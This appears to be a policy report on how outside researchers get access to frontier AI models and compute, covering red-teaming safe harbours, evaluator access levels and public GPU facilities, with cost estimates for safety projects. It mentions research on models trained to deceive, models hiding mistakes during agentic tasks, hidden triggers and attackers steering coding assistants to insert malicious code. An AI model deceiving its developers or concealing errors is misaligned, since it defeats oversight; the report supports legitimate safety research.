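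OpenAI likewise holds grantees to its usage policies. It tells anyone who loses access because of safety research to appeal through its help centre.

In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments:

- a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing faults;
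- a technical safe harbour, meaning a promise not to suspend their accounts or restrict their access for the same work.

A summary written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, explains why researchers might need protection from both lawsuits and account closures. They could be sued under two American laws, one against unauthorised access to computers and another against getting round copyright protections. Even if a company promises not to sue, it can still close an account. Researchers who depend on that account for other projects have more to lose than people with bad intentions, and may avoid sensitive tests altogether.

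It is hard to tell researchers from criminals, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher and a company that reads only prompts may see identical text from both. Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should depend on conduct that can be checked afterwards, such as obeying the law and reporting faults responsibly. They also insist that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Independent reviewers could decide disputed cases or approve researchers in advance, but the proposal doesn't settle who would pay and train them.

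#### What companies have done since

After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, permitted stress tests and adversarial attacks but made no explicit legal promise. Most of the other companies protected only conventional security work, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Stanford HAI, a university institute, described the companies' practices in a policy brief as inconsistent, opaque and burdensome.

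Progress since then is hard to see. On HackerOne, a website where companies publish rules for reporting security flaws, the record for Anthropic's older disclosure programme includes a safe harbour for ordinary security research, but the field for an AI safe harbour is empty. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic has moved reports to a newer programme that may have other terms. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still recommended both protections and noted that companies could grant them by contract without waiting for a law. It also recommended that companies promise not to retaliate against people who publish critical findings.

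Enforcement can still affect legitimate work. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of the security researcher @log4j, which had a balance of about $500, for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had been analysing the software of their own Samsung television. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologised, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. An OpenAI researcher had already said that the company had not banned reverse engineering and that the line was difficult to draw.

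The case concerned ordinary security research and attracted public attention. A doctoral student with few followers might wait longer than 11 days, which is already long enough to miss a conference deadline.

Users reported another wave of account closures on 8 November. 机器之心, another Chinese outlet, listed resold API credit and shared accounts among the common factors (*突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号*, 2026), but some people said they had only used the free version to read papers. OpenAI had not explained the closures, so nobody outside the company knows how many were mistakes.

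The same article describes new OpenAI usage policies, due to take effect on 20 November, that limit the use of its models and their outputs to train substitutes. Companies have a commercial reason for such a rule, since a competitor could copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. Safety researchers may also have to take care, because using a closed model to write training documents for a small test model is technically similar, even though the test model would not be a substitute.

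### Evaluators and the EU Code of Practice

Companies also invite selected organisations to test models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, asks signatories to give these evaluators "appropriate" access. It does not specify what that involves. Charnock and colleagues proposed a way to describe it in January 2026, using three dimensions: how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what the company tells them about it and how much time they get. They combined these into three access levels (AL):

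| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, with the option to switch off filters and refusals; the model's written reasoning; earlier checkpoints | Adds fine-tuning, sampling probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds internal values, gradients and fine-tuning to a goal the evaluator sets |
| Information | Outline of the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, its safeguards and how well they work | Adds the company's own test methods and more deployment settings | Adds the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports |
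| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues linked the levels to the code by comparing its wording with what companies had publicly reported. On this reading, AL1 is the minimum. AL2 includes access that at least one company has already provided, such as supervised fine-tuning. AL3 goes further than any reported access, since no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model. They acknowledge that companies may give more access privately than they report and that others could interpret the code differently. The levels are a proposal that regulators need not adopt.

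Companies can't simply make up for restricting one dimension of access by expanding another. Queries are unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so three days of internal access gives an evaluator very little. According to the paper, though, sampling probabilities can partly make up for a short test.

Programmes fall furthest short in how much time they give evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing tests to find obvious faults but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed runs. Longer access may delay the release, and the company may change the model in the meantime, so the results may not apply to the final version.

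#### A contracted evaluator and an academic applicant

Even AL1 gives evaluators much more than academics get from API credit. Academics with API credit test the released version with its filters on and know only what the company has published. But they have up to a year instead of a week, choose their own questions and don't need to negotiate a contract. Many safety questions, such as whether a model flatters its users, need repeated experiments more than early access.

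The timing of access also determines what a finding can change. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability before release, the company can delay the model or add safeguards. If an academic finds it six months later, the company can only correct it after many people have used the model. Other researchers, however, can check the academic's result by querying the released version, at least until the company retires it, while few people can check a result from a private version.

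In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test its next models before release, in addition to its work with chosen testing organisations and government institutes.

Anthropic ran another experiment in spring 2026, using data about how people use Claude. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and saw only totals by category. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

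The outside teams couldn't read the conversations, so they couldn't easily catch Claude's errors in sorting them. They tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but it contained more casual conversation than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there later produced misleading categories. Anthropic calls the pilot slow and resource-intensive and has not decided whether it can expand it.

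The contracts are the most useful part for other programmes to copy. According to the pilot's appendix, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that would help people break its rules. The teams could publish results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic altered or removed some categories that described ways round its safeguards, fewer than 5 per cent of the total in each study, and told the researchers which ones.

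### Who controls the access

In all these programmes, the company that makes the model decides who may study it. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) warns that developers can therefore favour proposals that match their own priorities or pose less of a commercial threat. It also found that the selection process may have too few staff and too little openness to earn trust. Researchers who hope to apply again may choose milder questions, even without pressure from the company.

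There is no public evidence of how often this happens. The companies don't publish lists of rejected proposals, so outsiders can't compare them with the successful ones. An outside panel that saw all the applications could find out without making them public.

Companies can also stop granting access to organisations far more powerful than a university group. Reports in September 2026 said that the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, would not get access to their new ones. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model for testing. If a national government cannot count on access, a doctoral student planning a three-year project on a closed model should have an open-weight one in reserve.

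Companies have serious reasons for keeping control. Security is the strongest argument against internal access, but it does not justify making a company the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith.

These programmes also cost money to run, because staff must read thousands of applications a month and answer evaluators' questions during a busy release. But reading applications costs about the same whether a company gives $1,000 or $10,000, and the seats for scientists show that both companies will subsidise research on a large scale.

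Misuse is the hardest objection to answer. A university address does not guarantee good intentions, and Anthropic has reported blocking researchers over possible weapons work (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). A blanket exemption for academics would therefore be unwise. It would be better to vet them as companies vet users in cybersecurity and biology, by approving a named account for a named purpose. If the account triggers an alarm, staff could contact the researcher before closing it.

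These reasons justify checks on applicants and limits on the deepest access, but they don't justify leaving the choice of critics entirely to the company they criticise. An independent body could select the researchers while the company kept the model on its own servers and handled security. A law could also require access. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses an audit regulator modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, has independent evaluation in its full title. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the bill and an October Reuters report on a fight over what independent reviews may make public.

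None of the academic programmes covers the strongest models. OpenAI's credit covers only public models, and Anthropic reserves non-public ones for a few partners who test them before release. Anthropic has opened its most capable class, Mythos, to a first group of life scientists through a programme it is developing with the US government, while other biologists and chemists remain limited to an older class. The companies also have models they have not released at all, and academics who want to know whether those models deceive their developers have to rely on what the developers choose to publish.

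## Which parts of the gap the facilities close

Company programmes offer closed models and very little computing, while public facilities offer GPUs and open models. The tables below compare the main options by what a researcher can do with each, and then by size, eligibility and the priority they give to safety.

| Facility | Queries | Internal access | Fine-tuning | Large-scale training | Closed models |
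|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) | Open models | Yes | Small adapters | No | No |
| NAIRR pilot | Open and closed models | Open models only | Yes | Models of about 7 billion parameters | Some credit from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Isambard-AI | Open models | Yes | Yes | Up to 1.4 million GPU-hours | No |
| Alignment Project | Open and closed models | Open models only | Yes | Within the grant | Credit possible |
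| CAIS cluster | Open models | Yes | Yes | Small models | Only with a Schmidt Sciences grant |
| OpenAI and Anthropic safety programmes | Closed models | No | Rarely | No | Released versions |

| Facility | Size | Who can use it | Priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | 32 GPUs, about 12 H100-equivalents | Researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator | None stated, though most uses concern model internals |
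| NAIRR pilot | About 1,800 H100-equivalents, shared with other users | Funded researchers at US organisations | Part of one focus area in six |
| Isambard-AI | About 5,400 H100-equivalents, shared with other users | UK organisations | None |
| Alignment Project | £27 million for 60 projects | Any country, but closed to new applications | Safety only |
| CAIS cluster | About 80 H100-equivalents | New groups only through Schmidt Sciences | Safety only |
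| OpenAI and Anthropic safety programmes | About $1,000 of credit per project | Universities and nonprofits (OpenAI), safety researchers (Anthropic) | A main topic or the whole purpose |

No facility offers internal access to closed models. The cost estimates below, for four hypothetical projects, help show what else is missing. They use the earlier figures of 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs per H100-hour and €2 per GPU-hour.

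### Studying the internals of a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know how Llama 3.1 70B represents whether a statement is true. The student records internal values for 50,000 texts of 500 tokens each, then tries 100 interventions on 5,000 prompts of 200 tokens. Processing these 125 million tokens takes 1.75 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs, or about 12 H100-hours at full speed. Research code runs much more slowly, so it is reasonable to allow ten times as long, or about 120 GPU-hours, which cost €240.

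Holding the model in memory takes more GPU time than running it. If the student keeps two H100s for eight hours a day over 60 working days, that uses 960 GPU-hours, most of them while the student is writing code and reading results. NDIF keeps this model loaded for everybody, so the student doesn't have to reserve GPUs to hold it. NDIF is also free and requires no proposal.

Many academics could manage without NDIF, since four A100s have more than enough memory for the model. A start-up request to the NAIRR pilot, which takes two weeks, would also be enough. NDIF matters more if the student moves up to Llama 3.1 405B, which is too large for most university servers.

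The student should still analyse the data on NDIF's servers, because downloading it would be slow. One layer of the 70-billion-parameter model produces about 16 kilobytes per token, so recording one layer for the 50,000 texts produces 410 GB. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested the system on a network that ran at 60 megabytes per second. At that speed, downloading one layer would take nearly two hours, and downloading all 80 would take more than six days.

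### Fine-tuning the same model to deceive

A second team wants to train deception into Llama 3.1 70B and test which detectors catch it. It trains four kinds of deception with three random seeds each, plus three honest models for comparison, making 15 models. Each model trains for three passes over 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens. That takes 6.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs per model by the earlier formula, or about 45 H100-hours at full speed and perhaps 130 in practice. The 15 runs take about 1,950 GPU-hours, and testing the detectors adds about 150. Doubling the total to cover failed attempts gives 4,200 GPU-hours, or €8,400.

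Memory is the harder requirement to meet. The weights take 140 GB, the gradients another 140 GB and the running averages 280 GB, so training every weight nearly fills the memory of a server with eight H100s. The team could use less memory by training only a small adapter, but then its results might not apply to a model whose developer trained all the weights.

British researchers could do this through Isambard-AI's Gateway route, which gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours within about a month. The NAIRR pilot could also easily support it. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes an example of an excellent request, which asks for 50,000 GPU-hours and 25,000 hours on Intel's AI processors to do 200 training runs. However, applicants may wait up to three months. Hao and colleagues found that the median project in their survey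 lasted 123 days, so the application could take about three-quarters as long as the research.

NDIF cannot do the full fine-tuning, but it could help with the detectors. If the team published its models on Hugging Face and NDIF agreed to load them, other groups could test their own detectors on the same deceptive models without needing a server.

The estimate rises steeply if the team uses reinforcement learning, which is closer to how deception might arise in a real product. The longest run described earlier took about 310 GPU-hours. If that was for an 8-billion-parameter model, the same procedure at 70 billion parameters would take about 2,700 GPU-hours, and 15 runs would take about 41,000. An American team could ask the NAIRR pilot for that much, but a British team would need the AI Open Access route, which gives no priority to safety research.

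### Testing a current closed model

A researcher testing a company's closed model needs no GPUs, because the company runs it. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the company's newest model hides its mistakes when it carries out a long task by itself as an agent. Each test might use a million tokens, because the model rereads its earlier work at every step. A thousand tests would then use a billion tokens, which cost $10,000 at an illustrative $10 per million. Only the company knows how much computation this would take, but if the model needed as much per token as Llama 3.1 405B, the whole study would use about 580 H100-hours at full speed.

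The $1,000 from a company safety programme covers a tenth of this. It would be enough to find a common fault, but not to compare three companies' models or to measure a fault that appears once in 500 tests.

The NAIRR pilot may be a better source of model access. In September 2025 Michael and Middelkoop listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies supplying models to it. One of their example requests is for $16,000 of GPT-4o tokens over a year to run a public data service. A safety group could make a similar request, but it could not hide its proposal from the companies, so OpenAI could see that someone wanted to use its credit to study its model.

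Researchers get the released model with its filters on, whichever route pays for their access. No facility lets academics examine a model's internal values to check whether they represented a mistake that the model concealed.

### Repeating a frontier lab's training experiment

The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about 70 million H100-hours, or €140 million. The table shows how long various training projects would take if a facility ran every chip nonstop on that project alone. For comparison, it includes the half of OpenAI's compute that goes to research and training.

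| Training project | H100-hours | NAIRR pilot's federal systems | Isambard-AI | OpenAI's research half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four variants of a 7-billion-parameter model | 80,000 | 2 days | 15 hours | 6 minutes |
| One 70-billion-parameter model (Apertus) | 6 million | 139 days | 46 days | 7 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31 million | 2 years | 8 months | 35 hours |
| One run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs | 70 million | 4.4 years | 1.5 years | 3 days |

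The facilities provide enough computing for work on small models. The four variants would use 80,000 hours, which fits within a single Isambard-AI award and is 1.6 times the request that Michael and Middelkoop give as a good example.

Training a model of Apertus's size takes more computing than any ordinary award provides. It would use more than four times the largest such award on Isambard-AI and three-quarters of the hours in that machine's latest call. The Swiss team showed that public machines can do the work, but someone has to decide to give one project such a large share of a national machine. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a congressional committee that NAIRR should reserve some of its capacity for a few very expensive projects every year, according to the American Institute of Physics. Reviewers could choose a safety experiment for one of those places, but they would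 not have to.

No public facility could repeat a frontier training run, and the shortfall has grown. In 2024, CSET estimated that the pilot's six original systems, all running at full capacity, could have trained GPT-4 in about 64 days. Most of that capacity was in Summit, which was due to shut down within months.

A lab's experiment can be smaller than a full run. At one per cent of the size, it would take 700,000 H100-hours, and the largest Isambard-AI award would cover two such experiments. Researchers could then test whether a training method makes small models more deceptive, but not whether the effect grows, shrinks or disappears at full size, which is what many safety experiments are meant to find out.

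### The ratio of public to industry compute

The federally funded systems in the NAIRR pilot had about 1,800 H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1,743,000 in December 2025, about 970 times as many, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 700 to 1,200 times.

The ratio depends on what one counts:

- NCSA says DeltaAI has 608 chips, while the pilot's materials list 456. Counting all of them lowers the ratio to about 900.
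- Only about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025. On that basis the ratio is about 480.
- Adding Britain's Isambard-AI to the public side brings it down to about 120.

Another way to measure the gap is to compare safety research in labs with academic safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that gives 5 per cent of its compute to safety, 50 per cent to making models more capable and 45 per cent to customers. The 5 per cent is an assumption, since labs do not publish the real share. For a lab of OpenAI's size, it comes to about 87,000 H100-equivalents. If one in eight of the pilot's projects concerns safety, and they receive an equal share of the time, academic safety research gets at most 225 H100-equivalents, and the ratio is about 390 to 1.

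Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. The pilot opened a few weeks later with about 480, excluding Summit, so OpenAI had about 215 times as much compute. That ratio has since more than quadrupled. It will probably be higher still this December, because OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending.

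None of this matters much for the student studying Llama 3.1 70B. The project needs two H100s, and a third would save very little time. The student could run the same experiment, and would have to write the same code, whether the ratio was 100 or 10,000. The team making deceptive models is in a similar position once it has its server, although a lab could try hundreds of training recipes while the team tries four.

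A large training run is different because the amount of computing is part of what the researcher wants to study. Nobody can learn how a model behaves after 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs of training by using 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs more carefully, so the ratio between the computing needed and the computing available determines whether an outsider can do the work at all.

The pilot has to spread its machines thinly, even for ordinary projects. It has supported about 900 teams and educators. If they had all shared the 1,800 H100-equivalents at once, each would have had two, about what the typical respondent to the Brown survey already had. Their awards did not all overlap, but the machines also had other users.

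### The case for rising returns

Average cost falls when many people share a facility. Supporters of shared facilities can make a stronger claim, which is that returns rise with scale: doubling the budget more than doubles the research. The simplest reason is that some costs do not depend on the number of users. If a facility has a budget *B*, fixed costs *F* and a further cost *v* for each project, it can support

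*Q* = (*B* − *F*) / *v*

projects. Suppose that the engineers and software cost $2 million a year, which is close to the yearly average of NDIF's $9 million grant, and that each project uses $50,000 of computing.

| Yearly budget | Projects supported | Effect of doubling the budget |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 20 | |
| $6 million | 80 | 4 times as many projects |
| $30 million | 560 | |
| $60 million | 1,160 | 2.07 times as many projects |

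The effect is large for a facility that barely covers its fixed costs and almost disappears for a big one. It is therefore a much stronger reason to add GPUs to a small service that already has a good team, such as NDIF, than to enlarge a national supercomputer. It is also a reason not to start ten small services that each have to hire the same kinds of engineers.

Shared tools also bring rising returns, because an improvement to a library such as NNsight reaches every user. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare this to the way other sciences pool money for instruments and databases. Academics have little reason to build such tools, because their careers depend on papers. Hao and colleagues found that only 1.5 per cent of the papers they studied were about toolkits or infrastructure. A facility can employ people whose job is to build these tools.

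Researchers would get some of the benefit without the facility. NNsight is free and works on anyone's own GPUs, so a funder could fund the software without the hardware. The hardware helps most with models that few groups can run.

Finally, a shared facility can bring people into a small field. Luikham, for example, studied deception as an independent researcher with no university machines. A newcomer may add more in a small field than in a crowded one, because many basic questions are still open and few people are available to check each result. The study by Chen and colleagues, in which ten times the hardware was associated with only slightly more citations, also suggests that giving modest amounts of compute to many groups would produce more than giving a lot to a few.

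### What evidence would show it

To test the claim, a facility would need to publish how much computing it delivered in each period, how many people used it and what they produced, for at least two sizes of the facility. It would also need to separate papers that relied on its machines from papers that only mention it. To test the argument about newcomers, it would need to count the users who had never published on safety before they started using the facility and were still working on safety two years later.

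No facility publishes all of this, but the CAIS cluster comes closest. Its users produced 32 papers in roughly the first nine months (about 3.5 a month) and 77 in the following year (about 6.5 a month). As far as its published descriptions show, the cluster had the same 256 GPUs throughout, so these figures can't show how cluster size affects output. Part of the rise is due to delay, because a project that started in autumn 2023 would usually have produced its paper in 2024.

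NDIF's figures are harder to use. NSF had released $6.2 million by August 2025, or about $190,000 per paper on NDIF's own list and $56,000 per paper on its later, broader count. That money also pays for software and training. NDIF's front page lists more than 1,200 members of its online community, but people can join without running an experiment.

The NAIRR pilot could provide the best test because its capacity has changed so much, with the loss of Summit and the addition of more than a thousand H100s. NSF has the list of projects, the hours each received and their final reports. If it published hours and papers by machine and by year, outsiders could see whether output rose faster than capacity. So far it mainly publishes totals, such as the 600 research teams and 6,000 students in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. The argument for rising returns is plausible for small facilities, but the evidence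 for it is still missing.

### Objections to shared facilities

#### Hosted models fall behind

NDIF's listed models are old, which weakens any claim about current systems based on them, and a student who starts with one today will publish in 2027. Hosting a newer model would be fairly cheap. Two servers with eight H200s each would hold Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4 in 16-bit precision, with about 250 GB to spare. Running them all year at €2 per GPU-hour would cost €280,000, about an eighth of what NDIF's grant provides each year. Realistic H200 prices would make it somewhat more expensive.

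Software may be the larger cost, since somebody has to make NNsight work with each new architecture. Academics also depend on companies continuing to release weights, and a newer server will not help if the best open models stop improving. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that academic researchers had already moved towards open pre-trained models built by industry.

#### General facilities pay for capability research too

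Safety research is a small part of the work done on public machines. NSF's article on the second anniversary of the NAIRR pilot describes five projects the pilot supported. One identifies crop pests, one plans radiotherapy for cervical cancer, and one tests whether AI can untie knots in a simulated rope. The other two bear on safety. One is NDIF, and in the other a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that attackers can manipulate coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code.

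The pilot's entire federal capacity is about 0.2 per cent of what OpenAI uses for research and training, so it cannot speed up the frontier much through computing alone. It is harder to dismiss the risk that an academic idea could spread to the labs and matter more than its GPU-hours suggest, so someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast might still object to the facilities.

Reserving machines for safety research does not prevent the work done on them from advancing capabilities. Gan notes that legitimate safety work can do this, and that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. The Stanford project on training methods, funded by the Alignment Project, aims to make models more predictable but also tests a way to train them faster. The best argument for reserving a share is that safety projects otherwise have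 to compete with other fields for computing time. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* recommends that nationally sponsored computing give priority to interpretability, safety and security, which would keep a proposal on deception from losing its place to one on crop pests.

#### People may be scarcer than chips

Cheap projects are almost certainly limited more by people and expertise than by computing. The study of Llama 3.1 70B needs only €240 of experiments, but it also needs several months of a student's time and a supervisor who can tell a real finding from an accident of the method. CSET's survey also suggested this. In Stanford's 2025 AI Index, quoted in Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), 51 per cent of organisations named gaps in knowledge and training as obstacles to using AI responsibly, and 45 per cent named resources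 or budgets. However, that survey covered many kinds of organisations and the question was not about research.

Some facilities now supply people as well. In June 2025, NSF gave extra money to PSC, the Pittsburgh centre that runs the Bridges-2 supercomputer, to provide a staff collaborator for each of the pilot's 30 projects there. These collaborators help with software and data, but they do not replace a supervisor who knows the field. Extending the arrangement to all 900 of the pilot's teams would be expensive, since it would take 90 collaborators even if each took ten teams.

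Research funding is also getting harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20 per cent fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year and that the success rate fell from 26 to 19 per cent. The NAIRR pilot requires applicants to have funding already, so fewer grants mean fewer people can use its machines. A funder who wanted more safety research from the same chips could reasonably pay for a postdoc and GPU time together, as Schmidt Sciences does.

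Training large models is the exception. The Apertus team had the people and still needed 6 million GPU-hours.

#### Demand will always outrun supply

In the NAIRR Pilot's first year, researchers requested more than three times as many GPU-hours as its present machines could supply. According to the pilot's guidance, if a good proposal needs more than the chosen machine has available, staff move it elsewhere and meet the request as far as they can, so a team that planned four variants may get enough time for only two.

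New supply is coming, mostly in small amounts. Voltage Park says it is giving the pilot a million H100-hours, enough to run 114 H100s for a year, and NSF's $100 million for regional hubs will add more. Requests will probably grow as fast as the supply of free computing, so shortage alone is a poor reason to give up on it. A queue does harm when it sorts people by how well they write applications, or when a two-day job waits behind a two-month one. Start-up awards, lotteries among similar proposals and shared copies of popular models all help with these problems without requiring more chips. The award for ACCESS, the other NSF programme that allocates time on these machines, ends in 2027, and the programme's replacement will matter as much to small safety groups as any new computer.

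### The International AI Safety Report's doubts

The most prominent doubts about closing the gap come from the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. It said that attempts to close the AI research divide "have not been successful". These attempts included wider access to compute, training in poorer countries and open models. The report added that such efforts would need a lot of money and time.

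This applies only partly to the facilities compared here, because the report mainly meant the divide between rich and poor countries, although it also named universities among those that cannot compete with large companies. Its statement that certain efforts are "unlikely to meaningfully mitigate" the divide refers to data centres built by Google, Meta and Microsoft, not to public computing. According to the report, there was little evidence either way on public computing, and new infrastructure might stand unused in places without enough skilled people. In the United States, demand for public machines exceeds their capacity.

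*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does not repeat the judgement. It narrows the scope to risks at the frontier of AI and drops the section on the research divide. Its remaining concern is more specifically about outside scrutiny of developers. The cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and would pass $1 billion for the largest runs by 2027 at that rate, so outsiders cannot afford to repeat the runs and check the developers' decisions. The companies also have stronger models internally than they offer to the public. However, Bengio and colleagues say that better open-weight models may let more researchers study highly capable systems, and that early experiments in spreading training across many separate machines may also widen access.

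That fits the four projects well. Open weights and a shared server are enough for the work on Llama 3.1 70B, but they do not help an academic who wants to know why a lab's unreleased model behaves as it does. More GPUs would not help either, unless the lab also shared the model or details of how it was trained.
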